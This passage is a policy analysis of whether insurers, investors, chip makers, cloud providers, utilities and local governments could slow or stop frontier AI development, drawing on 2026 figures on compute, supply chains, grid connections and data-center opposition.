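Insurers could matter even to a developer with plenty of money, because lenders usually require building projects to be insured. An insurer that refused to cover a data center against fire or storm damage could delay the loan and therefore the construction.

In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from policies they sell to businesses. A company that used a chatbot to advise customers might then have to pay for its mistakes itself. Some companies could respond by using less AI, which would reduce developers' revenue, but the exclusion would not prevent anyone from training a model. A developer with Anthropic's cash can also bear all but the largest claims without insurance. In the year after that report, the hyperscalers' spending grew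 faster than Moody's had projected.

An exclusion may still make developers more cautious, because they have more reason to reduce a risk they bear themselves. This influence is weaker than a veto, and it works only if courts make developers pay for the harm their models do.

### A fall in confidence

Investors watch the same share prices and read the same earnings reports. If they came to doubt that AI would pay for itself, they could all withdraw within weeks, even if none of them wanted to restrain its development. Their doubt would also remove the main obstacle to deliberately refusing to invest, which is the cost, because investors who expect a loss save money by staying out.

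Borrowing has made such a reversal more likely to do damage. The five largest hyperscalers have about $770 billion of debt and another $2.8 trillion of commitments such as leases and purchase agreements, 金融界 reports. All-Weather Media's *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (2026) puts the same commitments at $350 billion in 2023. The commitments now equal more than four years of the six companies' cash flow after dividends. According to Jones (2026), in *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known*, S&P suspects that the liabilities are larger than currently known, though its lead analyst saw no need to change any ratings.

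Interconnected describes how a downturn could reinforce itself. A data center earns nothing until it opens, so anything that delays construction, such as a local moratorium, forces its owner to borrow for longer. The extra borrowing is expensive because the interest rate on 30-year US government debt is above 5%. Investors who see slower returns and higher costs may then demand even higher rates. Some activists who oppose data centers fear that a bubble will burst and leave their towns with abandoned buildings, but they could help burst it by blocking construction.

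Investors kept buying shares in frontier AI companies despite bad news in the autumn of 2026. In October OpenAI reported annualised revenue (a year's sales projected from recent figures) of about $50 billion. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that this was $20 billion less than the company had told investors a month earlier, and that the gap set off talk of a bubble. Within weeks OpenAI had raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic's shares then closed their first day 17% above the offer price, even as US stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Neither episode resembled a panic, so they show only that demand for AI shares survived ordinary bad news.

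A panic among investors and lenders would stop more of frontier AI development than any single investor could, but much of it could continue. The hyperscalers would still have profits from their other businesses, and Chinese technology companies have their own income. Moody's expects the leading Chinese companies to invest about $140 billion in 2026, though it considers them more financially constrained than their American peers, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. If an owner of chips and data centers went bankrupt, a richer company could buy them cheaply and resume training.

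It is hard to predict how a crash would affect safety. It might leave only two or three developers at the frontier, which would make it less likely that one went ahead when it shouldn't and could make it easier for them to agree on restraint. But a developer short of cash might dismiss safety researchers or release a model early to bring in revenue. And because the slowdown would not have been anyone's choice, nobody could make it last until the safety work was done. It would end when investors thought AI looked profitable again.

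## Could chip makers and cloud providers stop frontier AI?

AI developers can replace one investor's money with another's, but only one company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. If any private company could stop frontier AI on its own, it is probably in the chip supply chain.

### The chain, step by step

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, owns no factories, so it sends its designs to a fab (a chip fabrication plant), where lithography machines use light to project the circuit pattern onto silicon wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Other companies make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one unit. Manufacturers build these units into servers, which a developer can buy or rent from a cloud provider.

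In the table below, the lithography and packaging shares come from Akimitsu. The memory figures are shares of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, from 박 (2026), *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*. The last column is a rough judgment of how long buyers would need to replace the largest supplier.

| Step | Serious suppliers | Largest supplier | Time to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | 1 | ASML, 100% | a decade or more |
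| Leading-edge fabrication | 1 at scale, 2 much smaller | TSMC, nearly all | 4 to 5 years |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3 | SK hynix, 50% (Samsung 33%, Micron 18%) | months for part, years for all |
| Advanced packaging | 1 at scale | TSMC, about 90% | perhaps 2 years |
| AI chip design | about 5 | Nvidia, over 60% | 1 to 3 years |
| Servers | many | none dominant | months |
| Cloud | 5 very large, many small | none dominant | weeks to months |

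Each EUV machine made by the Dutch company ASML has more than 100,000 components, and the company relies on 5,100 suppliers, according to Low, Turner and Dean (2026) in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. ASML shipped its first EUV machines in 2006, but commercial production with them began only in 2019. China has the strongest reason to build its own, because export controls have kept every EUV machine out of the country. Low and colleagues' starting estimate is that China will do so on a commercial scale in the late 2030s. Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that a Chinese startup has shown a prototype light source and promises to commercialise it within three to five years, but that experts doubt China can develop a viable machine within a decade. A Japanese or American company might be quicker, since it could buy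 parts from ASML's suppliers.

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes chips that other companies design. Its share of that business reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That figure covers chips of every kind, so it understates TSMC's lead in AI. According to 蘇 (2026), in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, Samsung came second with 5.9%, and TSMC's most advanced production lines for AI chips were running at full capacity. Samsung and Intel can both make leading-edge chips, but Samsung's revenue from contract work is only a twelfth of TSMC's, so it could not take over most of TSMC's orders without building new fabs. Fabs are slow to build. TSMC announced its first plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024.

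In 2026, technical trouble with SK hynix's newest high-bandwidth memory delayed customers' approval, and buyers had to find a substitute. Samsung's share rose from 21% to 33% in one quarter, and the research firm Bernstein estimates that it overtook SK hynix in the next (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). Buyers can therefore replace part of one maker's output within months if a competitor has the same product ready, but they could not replace half the world's supply that quickly.

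Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, lists Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei as the main designers of AI chips. TSMC makes the chips for all of them except Huawei, so chip design is less competitive than it looks. A developer that switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's, for example, still depends on TSMC.

### The smallest blocking set

At least two companies could each stop the supply of new frontier chips by refusing to cooperate, except in China, which has a smaller supply chain of its own. Their refusals would take effect at different speeds.

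If TSMC stopped making AI chips, deliveries would stop within months, once customers had received the wafers already in production. Samsung and Intel would then expand, using ASML's machines, and TSMC's refusal would have less and less effect over four or five years. If ASML stopped selling machines, fabs could keep making chips on the ones they had, and the main effect at first would be that they could not expand. But ASML's refusal would affect Samsung and Intel as well as TSMC, and its effect could last a decade or more.

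ASML also has some power over machines it has already sold, because they need its spare parts and engineers. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could disable TSMC's EUV machines remotely, a precaution in case China invaded Taiwan. The German company Zeiss is the only supplier of the mirrors in those machines, so it could probably block ASML in turn. There are more sole suppliers further up the supply chain.

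None of these companies could easily afford to refuse. AI and other high-performance chips bring in more than half of TSMC's revenue. If TSMC gave up that much income for the sake of safety, it would have to explain itself to its shareholders and to Taiwan's government, which regards chipmaking as part of the island's defence.

### What would keep running

Installed chips would keep working if production stopped, so the effect of a halt depends on how many chips are already installed and how new they are. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power in May 2026 equaled about 20 million H100s, Nvidia chips used as a common unit. The stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, 70% of the stock is less than a year old and 91% is less than two years old.

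AI chips typically last only a few years, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 proposal for a worldwide halt. But most of the current stock is new, so it would shrink slowly at first if production stopped. If every chip lasts five years, 91% of today's computing power would still be running three years later.

Frontier developers use less than half of the world's AI compute, so in principle they could also at least double their share by outbidding everyone else. They would still gain from better algorithms too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that those gains are threefold a year, the same rate as in Anthropic's illustration.

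If TSMC stopped making AI chips, it would still slow the whole field sharply. At its recent growth rate, the stock of AI compute would be eleven times as large in two years. Without new chips, a developer with a fixed share of that stock would then have one eleventh of the compute it had expected, and algorithms improving at their usual pace would not make up the difference. But TSMC could not stop a training run already under way or prevent developers from starting the next one on existing chips.

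### What the memory shortage shows about scarcity

In 2026 the world ran short of memory chips, though no one had refused to sell them. The market researcher IDC had warned of the shortage in *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025), which attributed it to demand from AI data centers and forecast that its effects would last well into 2027. A year later, IDC didn't expect relief until the second half of 2028.

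IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of the available capacity for DRAM and NAND, the two main kinds of memory (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). It expects smartphone shipments to fall 14% and PC shipments 13.9% in 2026, and the average phone price to rise 28.7%. Cheap phones are affected most, and IDC expects about 180 million phones priced below $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. New memory capacity will probably go to AI and servers first.

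Higher prices did little to increase supply. Third-quarter DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, but the volume shipped rose only about 4% (凤凰网, *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%*, 2026). Most major new memory fabs will not open until 2028. American cloud companies placed extra orders even after signing multi-year supply contracts (박, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*, 2026). The AI industry paid what sellers asked, and people who wanted cheap phones could not get them.

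A refusal by one memory maker would probably have a similar result. SK hynix had 29% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If it stopped selling to AI companies, the remaining makers would have about 71% of the market. AI uses half, so they could supply it by selling less to phone makers. Revenue is only a rough guide to capacity, and high-bandwidth memory would be harder to replace because SK hynix makes so much of it. Even so, phone buyers would face much of the shortage caused by a refusal aimed at AI developers.

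The shortage makes it cheaper for suppliers to refuse a particular customer. A chip maker that turns a developer away when demand is weak loses the sale, but when there is a queue it can sell the same chips to the next developer, perhaps at a higher price. TSMC or SK hynix could therefore favour developers that accept outside testing, at almost no cost. But the chips would still go to someone in the queue, so the shortage gives a supplier more power over one company without making it easier to restrain frontier AI development as a whole.

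### Cloud providers as landlords, investors and rivals

A cloud provider can stop work already under way by closing a customer's account, and some have done so on principle. In January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network, after the attack on the US Capitol. A judge declined to order Amazon to restore service, and Parler was offline for about five weeks until it returned with another host. In September 2025, Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit after reports that the unit had stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The Guardian reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon. Both providers had the right to refuse service and could afford to lose the business, but neither could stop its customer from moving to another provider.

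A frontier developer would find it harder to move to a new provider than Parler did, because few providers have hundreds of thousands of chips to spare. The largest developers protect themselves by using several providers. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and OpenAI rents computing power from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and CoreWeave, among others.

Like Broadcom, three of these providers own part of a customer, which gives them a reason not to refuse. Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic, and Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI.

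Google is in an odder position because it competes with Anthropic as well as supplying it with computing power. If Google cut Anthropic off and cited safety, hardly anyone would believe it, and competition authorities would look into the decision. The claim would be credible only if Google also paused its own frontier work, which it could do as a developer even if it supplied no computing power to other companies.

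A joint refusal by the big cloud providers to let their compute be used for frontier AI would also require developers to restrain themselves, because Google and Meta are frontier developers. Epoch AI estimates that those two, together with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held the most, largely in chips it designed itself. Even if all five refused, other owners would still hold 29%, or nearly 6 million H100 equivalents. That compute is scattered among many owners, but a rich developer could try to rent a good deal of it.

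### Providers as gatekeepers

Researchers have mostly looked for ways for providers to enforce government rules. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued that compute is easier to regulate than data or algorithms. Large data centers are visible, few companies make the chips, officials can count them, and sellers can deny access to them, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm.

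Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud providers should secure developers' systems, keep records of who uses large amounts of compute, verify what customers declare and cut off those who break the rules. Providers can do some of this without reading customers' data, because their billing records already show how many chips each customer used and for how long. That is enough to pick out the few customers who could be training a frontier model. The US Commerce Department proposed a rule along these lines in January 2024, which would have required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report some large training runs. It had not finalised the rule when the Biden administration ended a year later.

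Gatekeeping by cloud providers misses developers that own their data centers, and it requires providers to judge companies they have invested in or compete with. Later proposals for international agreements rely on it less. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of these proposals. Only two would require cloud providers to check who their customers are, while seven would send inspectors to the data centers. Inspectors can examine the chips Google uses itself as easily as those it rents out.

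### Who has used this power so far

No chip maker appears to have turned a developer away because it thought the developer's work was unsafe. Workers at chip makers have gone on strike, but over their own working conditions. When Samsung Electronics' largest union called the company's first strike in July 2024, it asked for higher pay, a clearer bonus system and an extra day of leave. Samsung said the strike did not disrupt production.

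Governments have used the chip supply chain far more, against rival countries. In 2019 the United States pushed the Netherlands to block the sale of an EUV chipmaking machine to China, according to Low and colleagues. In October 2022 Washington barred American companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips that fell just within the limits. The US government tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 to China in return for 25% of the revenue.

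In that contest the supplier was looking for ways to keep selling. ASML has also sold China as much as the rules allowed. China imported about 180 older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines between 2021 and 2024, and its chipmakers can use them to make chips two or three generations behind TSMC's best. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would block much of this trade. TechNews' *中方手上真的有 EUV？* (2026) reports that the US commerce secretary pressed ASML's executives in 2026 over whether an EUV machine had reached China, which ASML strongly denied.

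The controls have slowed Chinese chipmaking but have not stopped Chinese AI development. Chinese developers remain some months behind the American leaders, using chips they bought legally, smuggled, rented abroad or made at home. China also responded by restricting exports of gallium and rare earths, which American chip and equipment makers need. A state that restricts access to one step of the supply chain therefore has to expect retaliation at another.

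Controls also give the target a reason to build a replacement. According to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026), Chinese toolmakers aim to produce five lithography machines a year, all of the older type, while ASML makes 130. Analysts see little danger to ASML from those rivals unless the United States intervenes, according to *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026). A full ban would leave Chinese chipmakers with only domestic toolmakers to buy from.

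### Running an international halt through chips

Several groups have proposed that governments use the chip supply chain to slow or stop frontier AI everywhere. This approach is attractive because there are few sites to monitor. Fewer than twenty fabs are needed to make AI chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes how governments could cap the fabs' output, restrict what equipment they receive, or shut them down and confirm the shutdown from satellite images and electricity use.

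According to Koopmanschap and Barten, an agreement has to bring new chips under supervision, find existing chips that their owners have hidden, and prevent forbidden work on the chips it supervises. They think governments could bring new chips under supervision, because they could halt production if tracking failed. They also expect supervision to prevent forbidden work, since inspectors can cut the power to a building as a last resort.

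Finding hidden chips is much harder. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the buildings for only 15% of the total. Between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. Satellites reliably spot data centers drawing more than about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Half a million missing chips would fill fifty sites of that size. *The Closing Window* (2026), which studies how governments could lose the option of restraining AI, likewise finds that new chips are considerably easier to track than those already sold.

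Better algorithms make the search harder every year because they reduce the number of chips a training run needs. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold annually, a run that needs 10,000 chips today will need about 1,100 in two years and 41 in five. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore want to restrict algorithm research as well as chips. Their proposed agreement, led by the United States and China, would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 equivalents outside a supervised facility. They also considered scrapping existing chips and the factories that make them, so that a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, but decided against it because people would lose the AI they already use. They concede that there is not enough political will for even the milder version.

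Governments give the orders in all of these plans, which supports the objection that TSMC and ASML don't have a veto at all. The Dutch government decides whether ASML may export an EUV machine, and it made that decision under American pressure. A government can sometimes compel sales too. The US Defense Production Act allows the president to make American companies put government-approved orders first, so Nvidia or Amazon might be unable to refuse if the US government wanted frontier AI development to continue.

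The objection is mostly right, but it means that several governments hold the veto, and none of them controls the whole supply chain. American chip designers need Asian fabs and memory, and the fabs need foreign machines, as *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out. In principle, the Netherlands or Taiwan could each cut off the supply of new frontier chips to the West. But both rely on the United States for their defence, and Taiwan would be giving up its most valuable industry. Washington has persuaded allies to withhold chips and machines from China, but the Netherlands and Taiwan have little chance of withholding them from American developers unless Washington agrees.

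## Could electricity utilities and grid operators stop frontier AI?

Utilities seem better placed than chip makers to interrupt frontier AI, because a developer can stockpile chips but not electricity. However, American law rarely lets a utility refuse a customer, and a developer with enough money can generate its own power.

### How a data center gets its power

A developer in the United States usually begins by asking the local utility for a connection. Utah Code's *Large-Scale Electric Service Requirements* sets out the steps for customers who want 100 megawatts (MW) or more. The developer states where it will build, how much power it needs and when, and shows that it can pay for the project. The utility then has up to six months to study which upgrades its system would need, such as new lines or generators, and sends the developer an estimated cost and timetable. If they sign a contract,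 the state's utility commission has 60 days to approve or reject it. In most states the main terms come from a tariff, a published set of prices and rules for each class of customer.

The upgrades take much longer than the study. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, put the wait for a grid connection at seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and data centers.

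The requests have also become very large. The Delaware Division of the Public Advocate's *Delaware PSC Opens Docket for Large Load Tariff, Pauses Interconnections* (2025) reports that one data center proposed for Delaware City would use 1,200 MW. The whole state's summer demand peaks at about 2,700 MW. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing requests for more than 410 GW, nearly five times its record demand. Most of those projects will never be built, because developers and landowners often apply before they have financing or equipment. Knuhtsen and colleagues dismiss 311 GW of the Texas requests as phantom demand. That would still leave roughly 45 GW of data centers, more than half the state's record peak.

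### The duty to serve

Utilities have a legal duty to serve the people and businesses in their territory. *Utilities' Duty to Serve in an Era of End-Use Electrification* (Jermyn and Zimmerman, 2025) traces this duty to old English cases about mills and ferries, which judges required to serve anyone who asked because they often had no competitor. American courts applied the rule to railways and later to utilities, and every state now has a statute on it. In return for a monopoly, a utility must connect new customers, give them adequate service and keep serving them. It may put different kinds of customer in different rate classes, but it may not discriminate unfairly. The duty covers only reasonable requests. Jermyn and Zimmerman write mainly about local distribution and leave open how far the duty extends to the largest data centers.

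In Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, a utility must serve "any person, firm or corporation along its lines desiring same". A utility that thought a developer's next model was dangerous would have no obvious legal ground for refusing service. It could charge the developer for the upgrades and make it wait its turn, but it would have to base those terms on cost and engineering. Most utilities therefore lack the legal authority to refuse, which is the second test of a veto.

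### Who can change the rules

Some state legislatures have relaxed the duty to serve. The Virginia General Assembly's *Electric utilities; duty to furnish adequate service; delay in provision of service* (2026) will, from July 2027, let distributors delay service if the grid is short of capacity or connecting a customer would make it unreliable. Utah went further in 2025 by freeing its utilities from any duty to serve a customer of 100 MW or more unless they sign a contract with that customer. But the same law removes much of the utility's monopoly by letting the customer turn to another power company if the two sides cannot agree within 90 days.

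Utility commissions can also halt new connections. In 2025 Delaware's commission stopped the state's main utility from connecting new large customers until a tariff for them was in place. The utility supported the pause, which was meant to keep other customers from paying for upgrades needed for data centers.

Most of the new rules set terms for connecting to the grid but don't prevent it. *Utilities adopt large load tariffs* (Jaffe, 2025) reports that at least 36 utilities had special tariffs for large customers by December 2025. These commonly require upfront fees, long contracts, minimum bills, security deposits and payments for leaving early. Texas's Senate Bill 6, also passed in 2025, requires applicants to show that they control the site and to pay at least $100,000 for a study of the connection. None of these conditions concerns what the data center computes. Utah's commission could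 not add such a condition, because it must approve any contract that follows the statute and makes the large customer pay its own costs.

Grid operators, which run the high-voltage network across whole regions, also lack a clear right to refuse large customers. PJM operates the largest American grid, which stretches from New Jersey to Illinois. In November 2025 its independent market monitor filed a complaint asking the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to rule that PJM could reject large customers it could not reliably serve. Consumer advocates from several states agreed, but PJM objected that the ruling would narrow its options. According to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026), FERC rejected the complaint in March 2026 because the monitor had not shown that PJM would break any rule without this authority.

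PJM preferred a milder plan, under which it could reduce supply to large customers that had not brought matching new generation. In October FERC rejected most of that plan too, saying it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

FERC wants data centers to connect faster. In June it ordered six regional operators to justify or reform their rules, describing the aim as "speed-to-power". In its response, filed on 16 November, PJM proposed studying large customers and new power plants together in a one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*.

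Utilities and grid operators have some power over data centers that are already running, because they can cut off their electricity in an emergency. Texas's Senate Bill 6 makes large customers share in the blackouts when the state runs short of electricity. Some developers also agree to let the operator interrupt their service so that they can get connected sooner. But these interruptions end when the shortage does, and a data center with backup generators can keep running through them.

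### How much capacity is really late?

If the grid were holding back frontier AI, data centers would be opening late. Sightline Climate (2026), which sells data on energy projects, estimated that 30 to 50% of the data center capacity due worldwide in 2026 would not open by the end of the year. About 140 projects were due, totaling at least 16 GW. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that up to 11 GW of this capacity showed no sign of construction, although a typical build takes 12 to 18 months. Latitude Media (2026) reports that a quarter of the projects had not disclosed their power source.

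After Bloomberg used Sightline's US figures in April, other outlets ran headlines saying that half of planned US data centers had been cancelled. Knuhtsen and colleagues replied in June that Sightline had taken developers' announcements at face value.

| | Sightline Climate | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sites covered | 777 sites above 50 MW worldwide, announced since 2024 | North American sites of all developers they can find |
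| Main evidence | Announced dates, construction data, permits, connection timelines | Local filings, satellite images, site visits |
| What counts as delay | Missing the developer's own date | Missing the date SemiAnalysis had forecast |
| Result for 2026 | 30–50% of capacity late | Forecast moved about 1% in six months for hyperscalers' own sites, under 5% for rented ones |

Suppose a new company announces a gigawatt of capacity for 2026 but has no grid connection, money or customers. If nothing has opened by December, Sightline counts that gigawatt as late. SemiAnalysis never expected the site before 2028, so its forecast stays the same. Both firms can be right. A steady forecast means that delays were about as bad as SemiAnalysis expected, not that there were few of them.

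The two firms do contradict each other about how much is being built. Sightline found about 5 GW under construction in the United States, whereas Knuhtsen and colleagues say the two largest hyperscalers alone have more than that. If they are right, Sightline's figure is far too low, and its estimate of the share running late is probably too high. Satellite images are better evidence than press releases, but SemiAnalysis keeps most of its data for paying customers, so outsiders cannot easily check the claim. Both firms also had something to sell, as Sightline publicised its estimate while launching a newsletter and the SemiAnalysis article advertises the firm's forecasts throughout.

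Even in Sightline's worst case, with half of the 16 GW arriving late, 8 GW would open in 2026, more than the record of nearly 6 GW set in 2025. Neither firm counts the projects that nobody proposed because the wait for power was too long, though deterring such projects may be the grid's largest effect.

### How xAI built without waiting for the grid

xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, has twice avoided the wait by bringing its own generators. In 2024 it turned a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data center called Colossus in about four months. The local utility could not supply enough power that quickly, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. Environmental lawyers counted 35 of them in 2025, when xAI had no air permits for any. That July the county health department issued a permit for 15.

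For Colossus 2, also in Memphis, xAI put the power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI it needed no air permits because the turbines sat on trailers and each would stay for less than a year. According to a complaint described in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026), the site had at least 27 turbines, able to generate 495 MW, by April 2026. By October it had 69, according to *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (Lin, 2026). When the permanent turbines were late, the regulator let some of the temporary ones run for another five months.

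The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April under the federal Clean Air Act. The Justice Department tried to have the case dismissed, calling the data center "a matter of paramount national security", but Judge Debra Brown refused. On 30 October she also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case and ruled that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources".

The NAACP is asking for penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If each of the original 27 turbines counted as one violation, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion a year, which SpaceX could pay out of the $75 billion it raised in June. The NAACP also wants an order to shut the turbines down, which SpaceX could not avoid by paying. But the permanent turbines already have air permits, so xAI might lose only a few months of power under such an order.

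### Turbines, pipelines and air permits

A developer that leaves the grid needs a turbine maker, a gas supplier and an air regulator instead of a utility. This has gone badly at Oracle's campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, which is part of Stargate, OpenAI's data-center programme. The campus was publicly scheduled to be operating by the end of 2026.

Oracle planned two gas power plants, each designed to emit just under the 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year at which a plant counts as a major source of pollution. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, the state's environment department found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. The department ordered a public hearing after receiving about 7,155 comments. In April 2026 Oracle dropped the turbines and applied to use fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons.

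The fuel cells still needed gas, and the State Land Office had refused to let the only planned pipeline cross state land. FERC's staff then objected that the pipeline company lacked clearance from the state's historic preservation office, and in May FERC opened a full review. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the first power in 2029. A developer can choose among many sites, but a pipeline needs an unbroken route to the chosen site, so a single landowner on the route may be able to delay the whole campus.

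Large gas turbines are a possible bottleneck for the whole field. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the world's supply, far fewer than the thousands of American utilities. If all three refused to supply data centers, developers would struggle to leave the grid on a large scale. They could still use smaller turbines, engines and fuel cells, but probably couldn't get enough to replace the large turbines quickly. A refusal by one maker would matter much less. Waiting lists for major power equipment are already three or four years long, and buyers commonly pay 10 to 15% in advance to hold a place, which favours the richest developers.

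### Delay, price and location

Electricity is too small a share of a frontier data center's cost for price alone to stop one. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a site that draws a steady gigawatt spends about $530 million a year on power. Building and equipping it costs very roughly $40 billion, or $8 billion a year over five years. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the yearly cost by about 6%. Large-load tariffs protect other customers and deter speculators, but a hyperscaler can pay them.

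Delays do more damage, because chips without power earn nothing and soon fall behind newer ones. The largest developers protect themselves by holding land in several places and building wherever power arrives first. A three-year delay in New Mexico is serious for Oracle and OpenAI, but it gives their rivals no reason to slow down. Scarce power probably delays the field as a whole by closer to months than years, because total capacity keeps growing while individual sites stall.

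No utility or grid operator serves every developer, so none can stop the whole field. If one refuses connections in its territory, developers will mostly build the next data center in another state or abroad. While Delaware was pausing connections, other states were competing for the same projects. Louisiana approved a project of about 4,000 MW for a single technology company and, according to NARUC, the association of state utility regulators, created a "Lightning Initiative" to approve later projects faster.

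## Could towns and states stop frontier AI by blocking data centers?

Local officials in the United States can refuse to let a developer build a data center, whereas a utility must usually serve any customer who can pay. These officials have refused data centers more often than any other group that developers depend on. By October 2026, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had paused or banned them, according to ABC 10 News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). SemiAnalysis nevertheless expects developers to open more capacity in 2027 than in any earlier year.

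### What local and state officials control

Developers often want to build data centers on farmland that isn't zoned for them. They then have to ask the town council or county board to rezone the land, or ask a zoning board for a special permit. If the site is outside a town whose water and sewers it needs, the developer may also ask the town to annex the land. Residents can usually speak at public hearings on these requests.

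A town can also block a data center by refusing to supply it with water, because many data centers use water for cooling and the town often owns the supply. Residents sometimes vote on data center rules directly. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) counts 17 ballot measures that advanced during the 2026 election cycle, on matters such as noise limits, water use and whether voters must approve new projects.

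States issue the air permits that large generators need, and many exempt data centers from sales tax. Losing that exemption would be expensive but would seldom stop a project. If a gigawatt site holds $25 billion of chips and other taxable equipment, a 6% sales tax adds $1.5 billion to a total cost of about $40 billion, or just under 4%. The owner would also pay the tax on replacement chips.

### A local fight in North Carolina

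Natelli Investments, a property developer, planned a 250 MW data center on about 190 acres in Wake County, North Carolina. The campus would have had six buildings, each about 70 feet tall. Natelli needed local officials to annex and rezone the land, so it applied for both.

Residents organised petitions and protests and objected at public meetings because they worried about water, air quality and costs. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes one resident, Lorraine McAvoy, who argued that the utility's customers would pay for new infrastructure rather than the developer. Changes to the zoning ordinance then delayed construction, and Natelli withdrew both applications in early 2026.

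Natelli blamed the ordinance, not the protests, though the protests may well have led to the changes. Applicants who expect to lose often withdraw, so a count of formal refusals would miss many cases like this one. The project the opponents stopped was less than 1% of the capacity SemiAnalysis expects to open in 2027, and any AI company that might have rented the buildings could look for space elsewhere.

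### Counting the opposition

The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition. Its *Q1 2026* report found that opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. That roughly matched the total for all of 2025. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same three months.

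The second quarter was quieter. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that opponents blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion, and that the number of opposition groups barely rose, to 843. The dollar total was below the $98 billion in Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 Update*. But the 45 projects were still more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter.

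Towns were passing moratoriums quickly. *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1*, a blog post by Iceotope, which sells cooling equipment, counts at least 42 local bans between 2 June and 29 July, and its author calls the list incomplete. Seattle's council voted unanimously to freeze large new data centers after receiving more than 98,000 emails. Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, says most local moratoriums are pauses that give officials time to write standards.

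Some places acted before anyone had proposed a data center there. Harpersville, Alabama, passed a six-month pause because developers had approached neighbouring communities. Independence County, Arkansas, passed one that lasts through 2031, citing its limited water supply. Developers may never propose a project in a town that has already refused, which would leave opponents with nothing to block. So the fall in Data Center Watch's count may partly reflect the opponents' success.

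### Why so little capacity is late

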